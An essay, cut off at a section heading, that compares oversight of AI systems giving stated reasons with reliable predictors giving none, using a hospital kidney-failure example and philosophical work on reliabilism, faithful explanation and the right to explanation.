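# Should AI systems that report reasons face different oversight from reliable predictors that give none?

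## The question and the two kinds of system it compares

Oversight of an AI system is the work people do to limit its mistakes and answer for the harm they cause. It includes testing the system before use, monitoring it during use, and reviewing individual outputs. Many AI systems give no reasons for their outputs, such as a fraud detector that flags a payment or a program that marks an X-ray as suspicious. Such a system is a reliable predictor if tests show that its outputs are usually right, and those results are the only basis for trusting it. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce reasons for almost any answer. A system that states reasons with its output is a reason-reporting system, whether or not those reasons produced the output.

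Whether the two kinds of system should face different oversight is partly a practical question for hospitals, banks and regulators. It is also a version of an older question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. That question is whether a source only needs to be usually right, or whether the person relying on it must also have reasons.

### A hospital's choice

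Suppose a hospital wants early warning of kidney failure and can buy one of two products. One is a score tool that takes in a patient's record and gives her risk of kidney failure as a number. The other is a language model that takes in the same record, gives a verdict and writes a paragraph of reasons every time. For one patient, the paragraph might mention that her creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, has risen over three tests, and that she has just started a painkiller that can damage the kidneys.

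The hospital tests both on 100 past patients whose outcomes it knows, counting a high score as a prediction of kidney failure and a low score as a prediction of no kidney failure. The score tool is right in 92 cases and the language model in 90.

A difference of two cases is weak evidence about which system is more accurate. On the usual 95 per cent interval, 92 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 85 to 96 per cent, and 90 out of 100 with about 83 to 94 per cent. Results from another hundred patients could easily reverse the order. So the hospital's choice depends mostly on how useful it finds the paragraph and what extra work the paragraph creates.

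### Systems that fall between the two

The hospital could also buy the score tool and add a post hoc explainer, a separate method that explains each score after the tool has produced it. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses several types. Heatmaps highlight the parts of an image that mattered to the output, and counterfactual explanations identify the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Other methods replace the complicated model with a simpler one, such as a decision tree. Buijsman raises two separate worries about these methods. A user may not know how the explainer works, or she may know exactly how it works and still not know whether its explanation matches what the model did, which he calls fidelity. He thinks heatmaps do fairly well on fidelity but leave a lot out. If the highlighted patch contains a shovel, the model may have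 responded to its colour or outline rather than to anything a person would describe as a shovel.

An interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, is hard to classify for another reason. For example, a points sheet for kidney failure might give two points for age over 70 and three for rising creatinine, with an alert at five. It gives no written explanation, but the doctor hardly needs one, because she can add up the points and see which ones triggered the alert.

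The language model is also a predictor. It computes each piece of text from the text so far, and it produces both the verdict and the paragraph of reasons this way. If the hospital ignored the paragraph, it would still have a reliable predictor that was right in 90 cases out of 100. The model may write its reasons after the verdict or before it, in what is called a chain of thought. Either way, the hospital can check the verdicts against what happened to the patients without checking the reasons. Whether a product counts as a reliable predictor or a reason-reporting system therefore depends a good deal on how people use it.

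### What a different standard could mean

People who want "different oversight" for the two kinds of system may want it to be stricter, looser, or different in kind, and what they want may vary from stage to stage.

A stricter test for the score tool would use more patients, say a thousand from several hospitals, or set a higher pass mark. A looser test for the language model would pass it with 90 where the score tool needed 92, on the theory that doctors will read the paragraph it writes and catch some of the errors. A different kind of test would examine something only one of the products has, in this case the language model's stated reasons. The hospital could delete the new painkiller from the patient's record, run the language model again, and see whether the verdict changes. It can make the same deletion for the score tool, but that tool gives no reason to compare the result with.

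The hospital could monitor the two products at different frequencies, comparing predictions with outcomes every month for one and every year for the other. Staff could also examine different evidence for each. For the score tool, they have only the inputs, scores and outcomes, and they watch mainly for distribution shift, a difference between the cases the hospital tested the tool on and the cases it now sees. For the language model, they can also read the paragraphs, and might notice that several mention the patient's insurer.

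Human review means that a person looks at a single output before anyone acts on it. A strict rule would require a second doctor's signature on every alert, and a loose one would let a nurse act on the alert directly. The reviewer's job also depends on what the product gives her. She can only compare a bare score with her own examination of the patient, but if the product gives a paragraph of reasons, she can check whether the creatinine rose and whether a rise of that size means much.

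Accountability for harm comes last, when a patient has lost her kidneys and somebody has to explain or pay. A stricter rule would make the hospital or the seller liable without proof of fault, while a looser one would excuse them if they had tested the product properly. An inquiry into either system would have the test record and the inputs. For the language model, it would also have the reasons the model wrote at the time, which are useful only if they are true.

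A hospital could, without contradicting itself, hold the language model to a lower standard than the predictor in testing and a higher one in review, so an argument for a different standard at one stage does not by itself justify one at the others.

### Reliability and access to reasons

The philosophical case for trusting a good record starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gave the classic statement of this view, now called process reliabilism. Goldman developed it through counterexamples to other theories. In one, a man comes to believe a very complex mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning. His belief could not be false, but it is not justified. Goldman argued that the rival theories left out what causes a belief. Wishful thinking, guesswork and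 hasty generalisation tend to produce error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truth. He therefore based justification on the reliability of the process that produces a belief.

Under Goldman's theory, a process can justify beliefs without being perfectly reliable, so a doctor who believes the score tool about one of the eight patients it got wrong has a justified but false belief. Reasoning and memory need only what Goldman calls conditional reliability, which means that enough of their outputs are true when their inputs are true. By the same standard, a bad score computed from a mislabelled blood sample would not count against the tool. Reliability belongs to a type of process, not a single run, because only a type can be right 80 per cent of the time. Someone therefore has to decide how broadly to define the type. For an AI system, this is the problem of choosing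 a reference class, the set of cases over which its reliability is measured.

A believer does not have to be able to say what justifies her belief. Goldman's example is a person who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has long since forgotten the evidence. She cannot defend the belief when asked, but it is still justified.

Goldman was writing about minds, however, and with some hesitation he limited the relevant processes to events inside the believer's nervous system, which excludes hospital software. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) extend reliabilism to machine learning and argue that people who rely on these models are already reliabilists without saying so. They borrow a story about two bird-watchers who correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert is justified, even though she could not spell out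 the mental steps behind her answer. A well-trained bird classifier is in much the same position as the expert. (Juan Durán's computational reliabilism develops the idea for algorithms in general, and justifies an output by evidence of reliability from outside the algorithm.) But Smart and colleagues do not think reliability is enough where the stakes are moral. In those cases they also want robust human processes as a "wrapper" around the model's outputs, and continual checks that the model still fits the population it serves.

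The rival theory is internalism. Laurence BonJour, quoted in Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (2013), defines a theory as internalist if it requires that everything needed to justify a person's belief be cognitively accessible to that person. Other internalists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, require only that the justifying factors belong to the person's mental life. The access version is the one that bears on AI, since a doctor given only a score has no access to whatever produced it.

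BonJour's best-known argument against the reliabilists, from *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), concerns a man called Norman. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) retells it, Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City, without any accompanying image or feeling. BonJour concludes that Norman is not justified in believing this, even though the process that produced the belief is perfectly reliable.

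Goldman had anticipated part of this problem. He imagined Jones, whose parents falsely tell him that his memories of being seven are invented. Jones has excellent reason to trust them but keeps believing the memories. The memories are sound, but Goldman agreed that Jones is not justified in believing them, so he added a condition to his theory. A belief is justified only if the believer had no other reliable process available, such as weighing the evidence he already has, that would have led him to give it up. Jones fails this condition, but Norman meets it because he has no contrary evidence to weigh, so Norman's case still counts against the amended theory.

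One reliabilist reply is that people judge a belief by comparing its source with a mental list of sources they approve or disapprove of, and that clairvoyance resembles the ones they disapprove of. This would explain the verdict on Norman without making it correct. Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, points to the sense by which people know the position of their own limbs. Most people have never heard of this sense, yet nobody thinks them irresponsible for believing, without looking, that their legs are slightly apart. The dispute remains open. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, objects that BonJour's arguments assume a highly questionable idea of epistemic responsibility. Egeland (2020), in *The Problem with Trusting Unfamiliar Faculties*, defends the argument from cases like Norman's against three recent objections.

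BonJour concedes, though, that an outside observer who knew how reliable Norman was could use him as an instrument, like a thermometer. The hospital is in that observer's position because it has run the 100 cases, and the result is a reason it can inspect and cite, even though the score tool supplies none. So an internalist can accept a tested predictor. A doctor who sees scores on her screen but has never heard of the validation study is in Norman's position. The test record cannot give anyone a reason specific to this patient, and much of the disagreement about oversight is over whether anyone needs one.

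### Good reasons and actual reasons

The language model's paragraph seems to give reasons, but "reason" has two meanings that are easily confused. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it led to the decision. A motivating reason is the consideration that actually led to the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she then told the public that the tax was about child obesity, she would be giving a normative reason for it but not her motivating reason.

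The same doubt applies to the paragraph about the kidney patient. A specialist can confirm that rising creatinine is a good reason to expect kidney failure, but she cannot tell from the paragraph whether it influenced the verdict, which may have depended on something else in the record, such as the ward that ordered the blood test. A reported reason is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Creatinine may therefore be a good reason but not a faithful one. If the verdict did depend on the ward, a paragraph that said so would be faithful but would give a poor reason. Smart and colleagues hold that machine learning models lack reasons "in the strict sense", and a machine's "motivating" reason can only mean whatever in the input and the computation led to the output.

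### Four positions

There are four main answers to the question of how the hospital should treat the two products.

1. Tested reliability is enough for both, so the hospital should judge the score tool and the language model by their records and require reasons from neither, a view close to the one that Durán and Jongsma, in Buijsman's account, take of machine learning generally.
2. Systems that give no reasons should face stricter limits than systems that do, whether on the decisions they may inform or on how far anyone may act on their outputs alone.
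3. Reported reasons call for additional checks, beyond the tests of accuracy that both products need, to establish whether the reasons are faithful and what they do to the people who read them.
4. Standards should attach to the decision and its possible effects on people, whichever system contributes to it, much as Robbins, again in Buijsman's account, ties the demand for an explanation to the decision and not to the algorithm.

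## The view that tested reliability is enough for both

People who hold this view think the hospital should ignore the language model's reasons when it makes its decision. They argue that a wrong verdict harms a patient equally with or without reasons, so the hospital should test the score tool and the language model on the same patients and set the same pass mark. If the reasons help doctors, the benefit will appear in the results once doctors take part in the test. If no benefit appears, the hospital has no grounds for giving the model credit for its reasons.

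### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Much of medicine already relies on evidence that a treatment works, without an account of how. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and nobody is sure why it works. They gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood its mechanism. The philosopher Alex London built an argument on this practice in 2019. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) describe him as a figurehead of the camp that puts accuracy above explanation. They reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time.

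London also thinks that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Because this explanation sounded right, women lost far more tissue than they needed to until clinical trials showed that it was false.

If London is right, choosing a less accurate system because people can follow it puts patients at risk. Suppose the points sheet for kidney failure is right in 88 cases out of 100 and the score tool in 92. If that gap holds up, a hospital that uses the points sheet on 10,000 patients makes 400 more mistakes. Some researchers, though, deny that simple models have to be less accurate. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* rejects the charge that choosing the interpretable system is a "lethal prejudice", arguing that clinicians may prefer it to a more accurate black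 box. Their preference alone would not show that patients do better. But if doctors ignore a tool they cannot follow, its accuracy helps no one, and testing the tool by itself would not show this.

The comparison with drugs also has a weak point. A drug trial compares how many patients recover with the drug and without it. The hospital's test on 100 past patients only counts correct verdicts, so it cannot show that anyone would have fared better with the product than without it. London's examples therefore support testing both products much more thoroughly than the hospital has, with something like a clinical trial.

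A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen adds that people often expect a drug's effect to carry over from the trial to the clinic, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data, much as she would with the participants in a drug trial. They add that a system can give a rational-sounding explanation and still be wrong. That seems right, but the doctor can make the comparison only if the developer discloses who was in the data.

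### Other ways to get what explanations are for

In *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri (2021) summarises a 2020 article by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes it hard to use as a requirement. She thinks people mostly want it for other purposes, such as being justified in believing an output or ensuring that a system does not discriminate, and that they can achieve both without it.

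In the hospital's case, a suitable test can give the doctor good evidence that the score tool is usually right about patients like hers. To check for discrimination, the hospital can compare the tool's errors across groups. If it misses 5 per cent of the men who go on to develop kidney failure and 15 per cent of the women, the hospital knows there is a problem without looking inside the tool. A model that anyone can read may have the same fault. Women usually have lower creatinine than men, so a points sheet with one creatinine cut-off for everybody would tend to miss more women, even though it doesn't include sex.

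Comparing outcomes reveals discrimination only between groups that someone thinks to compare. A hospital that checks only sex, age and race will not notice if the language model treats patients differently according to their insurer, though staff who read the paragraphs might. So even a hospital that cares only about results could use stated reasons as hints about what to test. But it could not conclude that the insurer has no effect on the verdicts just because the paragraphs never mention it.

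### Computational reliabilism

Both arguments depend on good evidence that a system is reliable, and computational reliabilism is an account of what that evidence consists of. It was first developed for computer simulations. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, start from the problem of epistemic opacity, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys had raised. A process is epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know all the steps that matter to its result. Durán and Formanek say this can happen either because the computer generates and discards the steps too fast for her to access them, or because she can access them but no human has time to check them all. If justification requires checking every step, scientists are not justified in believing the results of most of their own simulations.

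Durán and Formanek drop that requirement. They apply Goldman's process reliabilism to simulations, so that a belief about a simulation's results is justified if a reliable simulation produced it. They borrow his example of an espresso machine. After a good cup, we can expect another tomorrow if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made the first one by luck.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also require anyone who claims that a simulation is reliable to give reasons for trusting the methods that support the claim. One of their examples is a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts from a random arrangement of residents. If the random-number generator is faulty, researchers cannot trust the results. The reliability of a simulation therefore depends on a chain of other reliable methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain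 ends. Their requirement moves the theory some way towards internalism, because somebody must have reasons for trusting the score tool, although the doctor using it may not need reasons of her own.

Such reasons can come from four sources. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its mathematical model correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether quite different models give the same result. For example, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic, only one of which represented people individually. The third is the past successes and failures of the methods, and the fourth is expert judgement. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement rather weak on its own, and they offer no way to measure how much reliability each source adds.

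Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They argue, for example, that medical staff are justified in trusting the chemotherapy doses a program calculates because the program is usually right. They put more weight on expert knowledge than the earlier paper did, partly because a system's reliability varies between institutions. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for instance, differed in reliability between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. They also hold that reliability can justify a doctor in believing an output without justifying her in acting on it.

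Durán and Jongsma also argue that explainers do not solve the problem of opacity. Suppose an explainer attributes a skin-cancer classifier's verdict to the size, shape and colour of a mole. The doctor believes this only because she trusts the explainer, which may be just as opaque as the classifier. They had in mind explainers separate from the classifier, but the argument applies equally well to the language model's paragraph, because an opaque computation produces that too.

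This argument is weaker than it seems, because a reliabilist does not need to see inside the explainer either. If tests showed that the explainer usually identifies what the classifier responded to, doctors would be justified in believing it by the same standard as the classifier. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this. They present computational reliabilism as a theory that does not require transparency, which seems hard to reconcile with their claim later in the article that transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

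*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to algorithms in general and contrasts two definitions of justification. On the transparency definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it and she has reasons to believe that account. On Durán's own definition, she is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time because people have specified, coded and maintained it using what he calls reliability indicators.

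He sorts these indicators into three types:

- Technical performance includes accuracy and error rates, but also how the developers collected the data, chose the design and dealt with errors. Past failures are relevant here. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses, had poorly tested software, cryptic error messages and no backup safety mechanism.
- Scientific practice is the extent to which the algorithm makes proper use of the concepts, theories and expertise of its field. For the kidney tool, a specialist might ask whether the label "kidney failure" in the training data meant what nephrologists mean by it.
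- Social assessment is what happens when other people try to replicate the results, argue about them and decide whether to accept them.

BenevolentAI, a search system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, has indicators of all three types. Its search method had a good record, and it drew on a graph of known relations between genes, diseases and drugs. Other scientists then warned that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against other viruses, especially in immunodeficient patients, and the researchers who had proposed the drug accepted that the system's result could be relied on only in some cases. Durán also imagines a version of the system that finds a drug from patterns in data alone, with no medical knowledge built in. He thinks researchers should not take its output at face value, but could come to believe it after clinical trials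 and comparison with what they know about the disease. A system that gives no reasons can therefore meet his standard, much as lithium met London's.

### An accurate classifier that Durán calls unreliable

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Durán uses it to show that reliability is more than accuracy. Wu and Zhang had over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The rest showed people whom courts had convicted or the police wanted. The network scored 0.954 on a measure called the area under the curve, which Durán reads as being right about 95 per cent of the time. (Strictly, the figure means that if one picks a criminal and a non-criminal at random, the network gives the criminal the higher score in about 95 per cent of such pairs.)

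To rule out that the network had merely memorised the photographs, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. So the original network had probably picked up some real difference between the two sets of photographs, but that difference may have had nothing to do with crime.

Durán concludes that Wu and Zhang have no justification for believing from someone's face that he is a criminal, however accurate their network is. The network does well on some technical measures, but it has no connection to criminology, psychology or the study of law. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that no photograph shows. Durán adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings. He compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets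 well but was wrong about how they move.

Durán defines an algorithm as reliable if its outputs are true most of the time, which creates a difficulty because this network's outputs apparently are. The indicators make more sense as evidence of how often a system will be right on new cases than as part of what reliability is. If they were part of it, a system could be right 95 per cent of the time, everywhere and for ever, and still be unreliable because its makers ignored criminology. Durán says that reliability is a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, not merely a track record, and he doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of faces. Without a good theory of why faces should reveal criminality, there is little reason to expect the 95 per cent accuracy to hold outside Wu and Zhang's collection.

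Even if it did hold, the network would be a poor guide to who is a criminal. Suppose it is right about 95 per cent of criminals and 95 per cent of everyone else, and the police run it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are criminals. It will flag 95 of the criminals and 495 of the others. It is still right about 9,500 people, but roughly five in six of those it flags are innocent. So even someone who cares only about tested performance needs more than a single pass mark for accuracy. The test also has to show how often each kind of verdict is right among the people on whom the system will be used.

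Durán thinks transparency would not have helped Wu and Zhang, because the features inside the network that account for its high score cannot also show that its verdicts deserve belief. But he concedes in a footnote that an explainer might have revealed that the network was ignoring everything scientifically relevant in the pictures. The hospital could use the language model's paragraphs in the same way, provided they are faithful. If a paragraph reveals that a verdict depended on which ward ordered the blood test, a specialist has reason to doubt that the model will be right 90 per cent of the time in a hospital with different wards. Computational reliabilists can accept this as evidence about reliability. They deny only that a system must supply such evidence before anyone can trust it.

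### Including the person who reads the output

In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma reply to commentaries on their article on medicine. They identify two common worries about computational reliabilism itself: whether it has any merit as an alternative to transparency, and how it can deliver trust if it is necessary but not sufficient. They attribute part of the resistance to "a practice too deeply rooted in transparency". That might explain the critics' reluctance, but it does not show that they are mistaken.

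Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that computational reliabilism assesses the wrong process. The theory is supposed to say when a person's belief is justified, but a program does not produce that belief by itself, because the person has to interpret the output. Schmidt and Blatt discuss a rescue robot for police and emergency crews, whose object-recognition software might label something "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more cautious. The same output may therefore be part of a reliable process for the expert and an unreliable one for the novice. The robot also maps radiation, but its makers designed the map for solid sources, and a police officer who does not know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory.

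Durán has accepted at least part of the objection. Schmidt and Blatt quote another paper from 2025, in which he writes that the process is broader than the algorithm and includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain it. They complain that he does not work out what follows from this.

The hospital therefore needs a different test, which measures how doctors perform with each product. Suppose its doctors are right in 85 of the 100 cases when they work alone. With the language model, they read the paragraphs, correct five of its ten errors and wrongly overrule two of its correct verdicts, so they are right in 93 cases. With the score tool, they see only a number, correct one of its eight errors and wrongly overrule three correct verdicts, so they are right in 90. The language model does better in this test, although the score tool did better in the original one. The result could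 also go the other way, if fluent paragraphs persuaded doctors to accept wrong verdicts. Either way, the hospital holds both products to the same standard, which is how often doctors using them reach the right answer.

Schmidt and Blatt also think that being right "most of the time" is too vague to serve as a pass mark, and that the mark should rise with the stakes. In a familiar example they use, someone who remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays can reasonably put off paying in a cheque if the worst that can happen is a small fine, but she ought to check the opening hours first if a delay would be disastrous. Similarly, 92 correct verdicts out of 100 may be good enough for ordering another blood test but not for starting dialysis. The hospital therefore has several pass marks, but they depend on how the product is used, not on whether it gives reasons.

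Most patients and many doctors cannot judge whether a system is reliable, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would assess both the technology and the people using it. They would also need an account of the system's main parts, the important design choices and the problems the developers expect. This restores some transparency about how the developers built the system, but not about why it gave a particular output.

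Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, make the person part of the process that the theory assesses. They apply computational reliabilism to the interaction between a person and an AI system under fixed rules for how she uses it. A patient or regulator is then justified in accepting the result if and only if a reliable interaction produced it. One indicator of reliability is complementarity, which means that the person and the system together make smaller errors than either makes alone. If L is the average error, the condition is:

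L(team) < min(L(person), L(AI))

In the hospital example, doctors working with the language model make 7 errors, compared with 10 for the model alone and 15 for the doctors alone, so the combination achieves complementarity. Doctors working with the score tool make 10 errors, which is fewer than the doctors make alone but more than the tool's 8, so the hospital would get more correct verdicts by following the tool alone.

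Ferrario and colleagues do not regard complementarity as necessary for reliability, since nobody can improve on a system that is always right. It is not sufficient either. If a doctor and a model are each wrong half the time, and together they are wrong 45 per cent of the time, they achieve complementarity because they do better together than either does alone, but they are still useless. Results can also be good on average but bad for one group of patients, and the improvement may take up more of the doctors' time than it is worth. The hospital can only measure complementarity once it knows what happened to the patients, so a doctor cannot use the measure to decide whether to believe the model's current verdict.

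Complementarity is also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than 100 studies. People working with AI often did better than people working alone, but on average they did not do better than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In prediction tasks, which include the hospital's, they did worse. If only tested performance mattered, the hospital should stop doctors from overruling a product wherever their corrections make the results worse. Durán and Jongsma would not go that far. They want a physician to stay involved because somebody has to discuss the risks and the patient's values with her before deciding on treatment, and a test of accuracy does not measure that discussion.

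## The view that systems without reasons should be held to stricter limits

A patient may want more from the score tool than accuracy. Suppose the hospital has too few kidney specialists and uses the tool to decide who sees one. A patient whose low score means she doesn't see a specialist may want to know whether the tool had the right blood test, what would have changed her score, and who chose to ration appointments this way. Telling her only that the tool is right in 92 cases out of 100 answers none of these questions. People who favour stricter limits think the hospital owes her the answers. Where it cannot give them, they would bar the tool from such decisions or allow it only under extra conditions, however well it does in tests.

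### Planning around rules and contesting mistakes

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues from the position of the person affected. She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and thinks such a limit must meet three conditions. It must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that are tolerable to everyone affected.

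She has in mind an interest in informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in what the rules are, planning one's behaviour around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare offices. In Kafka's *The Trial*, the police arrest Josef K. under a law he does not know and never tell him the charge, so he could not have obeyed the law and cannot defend himself.

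Vredenburgh thinks opaque algorithms put many people in a milder version of his position. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that rated the city's teachers. Its ratings helped determine who was fired, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

It is less obvious that people need an explanation as well as evidence that something has gone wrong. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. That evidence was enough for Behm, whose father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most applicants don't have such help. Someone who hears that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer used it to judge how trustworthy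 she is, or that it is a doubtful guide to trustworthiness. To contest the decision, she also needs to know why the employer used her score.

The condition about cost is the hardest to meet. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, and tailoring one to each person would cost too much. Vredenburgh responds that decision-makers owe people a high-level description of the rules and the main reasons for them, along with free expert help in using it, much as caseworkers help people claim welfare. To plan, people also need to know what generally produces the result the rules reward, such as which habits make borrowers likely to repay.

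Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, shows how much people can learn from a system's general rule. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. If she had claimed benefits only while out of work, she might owe nothing and still receive a bill. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

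Vredenburgh's limits on opaque systems depend on the stakes. When little is at stake, the right to explanation does not apply. When a high-stakes decision imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would rule out any opaque procedure that gives those people no chance to learn how to meet its rules. She allows more abstract explanations for benefits, provided that the people competing for the benefits are equally well placed to understand what the rules require.

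She does not usually ask for the motivating reasons behind a single decision. The rules must at least approximately describe how the institution decides, but the reasons offered for them are normative. The hospital could therefore meet much of her demand while using the score tool. It could publish a tested approximation of how the tool ranks patients, explain the medical case for ranking them that way, and pay someone to help patients challenge errors. The language model's paragraph would not replace these measures, because it concerns one patient and states no general rule, and another patient with a similar record might get a paragraph that gives different reasons. On this argument, writing reasons does not by itself give the language model an advantage.

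### What those with power owe the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2024) argues that people other than the patient who misses her appointment also have a complaint. He thinks the duty to explain is owed first to the whole political community.

Lazar begins his argument by defining power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. Such power threatens individual liberty, equality between citizens and collective self-government. Good results alone do not remove the threat, since people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. Those who govern must also follow proper procedures and have the right to govern, a right that he thinks must come from democratic authorisation.

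Lazar's next premise is that these conditions require publicity, meaning that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they hold. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people it picks, and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter. You cannot tell a real constable from an impostor, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give any of the constables authority. If citizens can check legitimacy and authority only with the help of explanations, those who govern owe them explanations.

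Lazar wants explanations of the whole decision system more than of each output. He thinks citizens or their representatives should be able to learn which rules the system applies, what data its developers trained it on, whether it treats like cases alike, who authorised its use, and whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result. He does not think this requires a technical account of how a complex model works internally.

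London's examples of lithium and aspirin seem to count against Lazar, because most patients would choose the treatment that works better over the one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has three features that many uses of power lack. Researchers can measure whether a treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. When a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he will be rearrested, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. Lazar's reply is persuasive, but it also limits his argument. The hospital can check the score tool's predictions against what happens to patients, so his case is weaker for predicting kidney failure than for detention before trial. It becomes stronger when the hospital uses the predictions to ration appointments, because waiting to see who falls ill can't show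 whether a rationing rule is fair.

Lazar's argument requires faithful explanations, at least of the system as a whole. He argues that a good justification for a decision is not enough, because citizens need to know how officials actually reached it. He also wants evidence that the features driving a system's outputs are relevant to the decision. But a hospital can provide much of this for a system that gives no reasons by disclosing the training data, naming the people who approved the tool, and testing how changes to the inputs affect the score. COMPAS, a program that informs detention decisions in American courts, does badly by this standard partly because the company that owns it keeps it secret, and even a simple points sheet would do badly if a hospital kept it secret.

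### Fair procedures for scarce treatments

In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) accept that accuracy matters when treatment is scarce, because a bad prediction can waste an organ. But they distinguish justice in outcomes from justice in procedures. A patient who loses the chance of a transplant has a claim to a fair process even if the decision produces the best total result.

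Their example is the allocation of livers. For about two decades, most countries gave priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting, commonly identifying them with a score called MELD. Its only inputs are creatinine, bilirubin (a waste product the liver normally removes) and a measure of how fast the blood clots. Britain's newer Transplant Benefit System uses 28 variables, seven about the donor and 21 about the recipient, to estimate which patient would benefit most from a given liver. This system is harder to follow, but doctors can still work out how much weight each variable carries. Neural networks, which learn complicated patterns from past cases, have predicted survival after transplants more accurately than such models, but doctors cannot report those weights when they use them.

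This makes unfairness harder to detect. Developers can remove a patient's address, occupation and ethnicity from the data, but a combination of clinical measurements may carry some of the same information. The network may then rank a patient lower partly because of where she lives, without anyone intending it. Only a faithful explanation would reveal this, since an unfaithful one could give good medical reasons and leave it out.

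Rueda and colleagues do not rule out the use of such networks in hospitals. They worry less about an opaque system that decides the order in which patients get beds than about one that decides who gets none, and they want people to make the final decision. They would also require the hospital to compare alternatives, consider what would be lost by not using the system, and monitor public opinion. A hospital that cannot explain a prediction should at least explain why it adopted the system, how the developers guarded against bias, and what ethical criteria govern the allocation. Good reasons are enough for this institutional explanation, as long as they are also the criteria the hospital applies.

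The public opinion evidence they cite gives their view limited support. In a 2022 study by Nussberger and colleagues, people valued both accuracy and interpretability, but tended to give up interpretability when the two conflicted over scarce medical treatment. Members of two citizens' juries mostly made the same choice for kidney transplants, though they put explainability first in criminal justice. Majority opinion cannot settle what is fair to the patient who loses out. But suppose that of 100 patients who receive livers, 90 survive if a neural network selects them and 86 if an explainable formula does. Anyone who prefers the formula has to justify four more deaths, and procedural fairness might do that if the network's choices were discriminatory. It is much harder to see how it could if the only complaint were that nobody could explain them.

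### Who is responsible for a decision made with a machine

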